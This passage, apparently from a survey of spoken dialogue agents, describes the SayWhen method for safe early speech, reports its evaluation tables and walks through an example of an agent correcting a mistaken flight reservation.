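A robot can also show that it is unsure before it makes a mistake. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built a model for robots that understand speech but have few ways to communicate other than carrying out the task. They implemented it in a pick-and-place robot and tried two ways to show uncertainty. If the robot approached the grey box hesitantly, for instance, the user would have time to object before it picked the box up. Hough, Baptista de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *FLUIDITY*, set out the aims of a later project to define and measure fluid interaction between people and robots.

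### Saying only what every likely ending supports

An agent that speaks early will need fewer repairs if what it says remains true however the request ends. *SayWhen* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose such sentences. In its example, a user has so far said "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether". The rest could be about tracking, a return, an exchange or a cancellation. The agent needs the order details in every case, so it can fetch them and say "I'll pull up the order".

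The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes four plausible endings and a plan for each.
2. Software looks for a step that all four plans share, leaving out details on which they differ. It never chooses a question, a confirmation or a state-changing action.
3. The software expresses that step with a fixed phrase that adds no further claim.
4. It prepares the audio but holds it for at least 400 milliseconds. If the transcript shows a correction or a different order number before playback starts, the software blocks the phrase for the rest of the turn.

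The block, which the paper calls a veto, doesn't work once the phrase has started to play. In the flight request with two corrections, the user says "June first" at 2.3 seconds and "no, wait" at 3.1. If planning took no time, the hold would end at 2.7 seconds. If all four endings kept Rome, the agent could say "I'll look for flights to Rome" before the correction. If one changed the city, the shared step would be only a flight search, and "I'll look for flights" would still be true after the correction.

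Huang and colleagues tested the choice of phrase on 72 unfinished requests they had constructed, each with four possible endings. They counted early speech as useful if it referred to the user's task and did not conflict with the actual ending, so "okay" and "one moment" did not count. They gave each conflict a severity score of up to 3.

| How the agent chose what to say | Useful early speech | Mean severity of conflicts |
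|---|---|---|
| From the single most likely ending | 8.2% | 0.068 |
| A step shared by all four generated endings | 6.0% | 0 |
| Fixed rules for requests about orders | 31.7% | 0 |
| Fixed rules, or a shared step where no rule applied | 32.0% | 0 |
| A step shared by the four endings written for the test | 64.5% | 0 |

Each conflict here scored 2 or 3, so a mean of 0.068 corresponds to conflicts in about 2% to 3% of cases. When the agent relied on the single most likely ending, roughly a quarter of its early phrases were therefore wrong. The shared steps avoided this, but 6.0% is only about four of the 72 requests, which is too few to conclude that conflicts would be rare in use.

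The language model typically took 1.6 seconds to write its endings and plans, and the user had often finished by then. Without that delay, useful early speech rose from 6.0% to 22.2%. The fixed rules, which had no such delay, recognised requests to track, return, exchange, cancel or modify an order. They accounted for nearly all of the full system's useful speech. A developer whose agent handles only a few kinds of request might do well to start with a list of safe phrases.

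Ignoring the less likely endings didn't help much. When the phrase had to fit only enough of the most likely endings to cover half the estimated probability, the full system's useful speech rose by 2.6 percentage points, but conflicts rose from zero to 3.0% of cases.

Huang and colleagues also ran the fixed rules on 30 shop tasks from the simulated customer calls of *τ-Voice*, with four policies for when to speak:

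| Policy | Tasks completed | Tasks with useful early speech and no conflict | Tasks with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the phrase and block it after a correction | 16 | 21 | 1 |
| Hold the phrase but never block it | 14 | 19 | 1 |
| Speak as soon as the audio is ready | 18 | 23 | 0 |
| Wait for the user to finish | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Early speech with the veto left task success unchanged at 16 of 30, although the uncertainty ranges from 20 percentage points worse to 20 better. Speaking at once, with neither a hold nor a veto, had the best results in every column. Each policy ran only once per task, so the differences could be chance, but the test provides no evidence that the veto helps. (The one conflict under the veto policy involved a misheard order number that the agent never said aloud.)

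In the 22 tasks where the agent with the veto spoke early, it began an average of 1.51 seconds before the user's speech ended. In one, the caller says "Hi, I need to exchange a digital camera I bought", and the agent starts speaking 1.6 seconds before the caller finishes. Many evaluations would count this as speaking over the user. Huang and colleagues say their measure does not cover whether the agent chose a good moment to speak. They did not measure how soon the real answer followed, or ask people what they thought of the interruptions. The agent could prepare the same phrase without saying it aloud, then say it as soon as the user stopped, which would fill the silence without the overlap.

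### An example of a good repair

Suppose the agent has said "I'm reserving your flight to Rome", and the user answers, "No, to Milan, on June third." The agent has already reserved a seat, but the airline confirms that it has released it without a charge. The agent could say:

"Sorry, I reserved a seat to Rome. I've cancelled it, and there's no charge. I'm now looking for flights to Milan on June third."

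Naming the wrong action lets the user check that the agent has correctly identified its mistake. People do this too, as when the woman said that she didn't mean the shelters. The evidence for this practice comes from conversations between people, and none of the work on the systems described here compared it with a plain "sorry".

The agent then states whether the action took effect. If it said only "Sorry, Milan", the user might wonder whether they also had a seat to Rome. Real users' conversations with these systems involved only dictated numbers and a game, so this part is untested with real users. The case for it is practical, and it depends on the agent knowing what happened. If the airline has not replied, the agent should say, "I've asked the airline to cancel the seat to Rome, but it hasn't confirmed yet." If cancelling costs money, the agent should state the fee and ask before going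 ahead.

The last sentence repeats the corrected request, so the user can object again if the agent has misheard "Milan" or the date. This repetition is the part with the most support. NUMBERS corrects a group of digits the same way, and people preferred that system, though they judged it as a whole.

There is no good evidence on how long a repair should be or whether it should include an apology. One could test this by having an agent make the same wrong booking for several groups of users, giving each group a different repair, and then asking the users which flights they now have and what they have paid.
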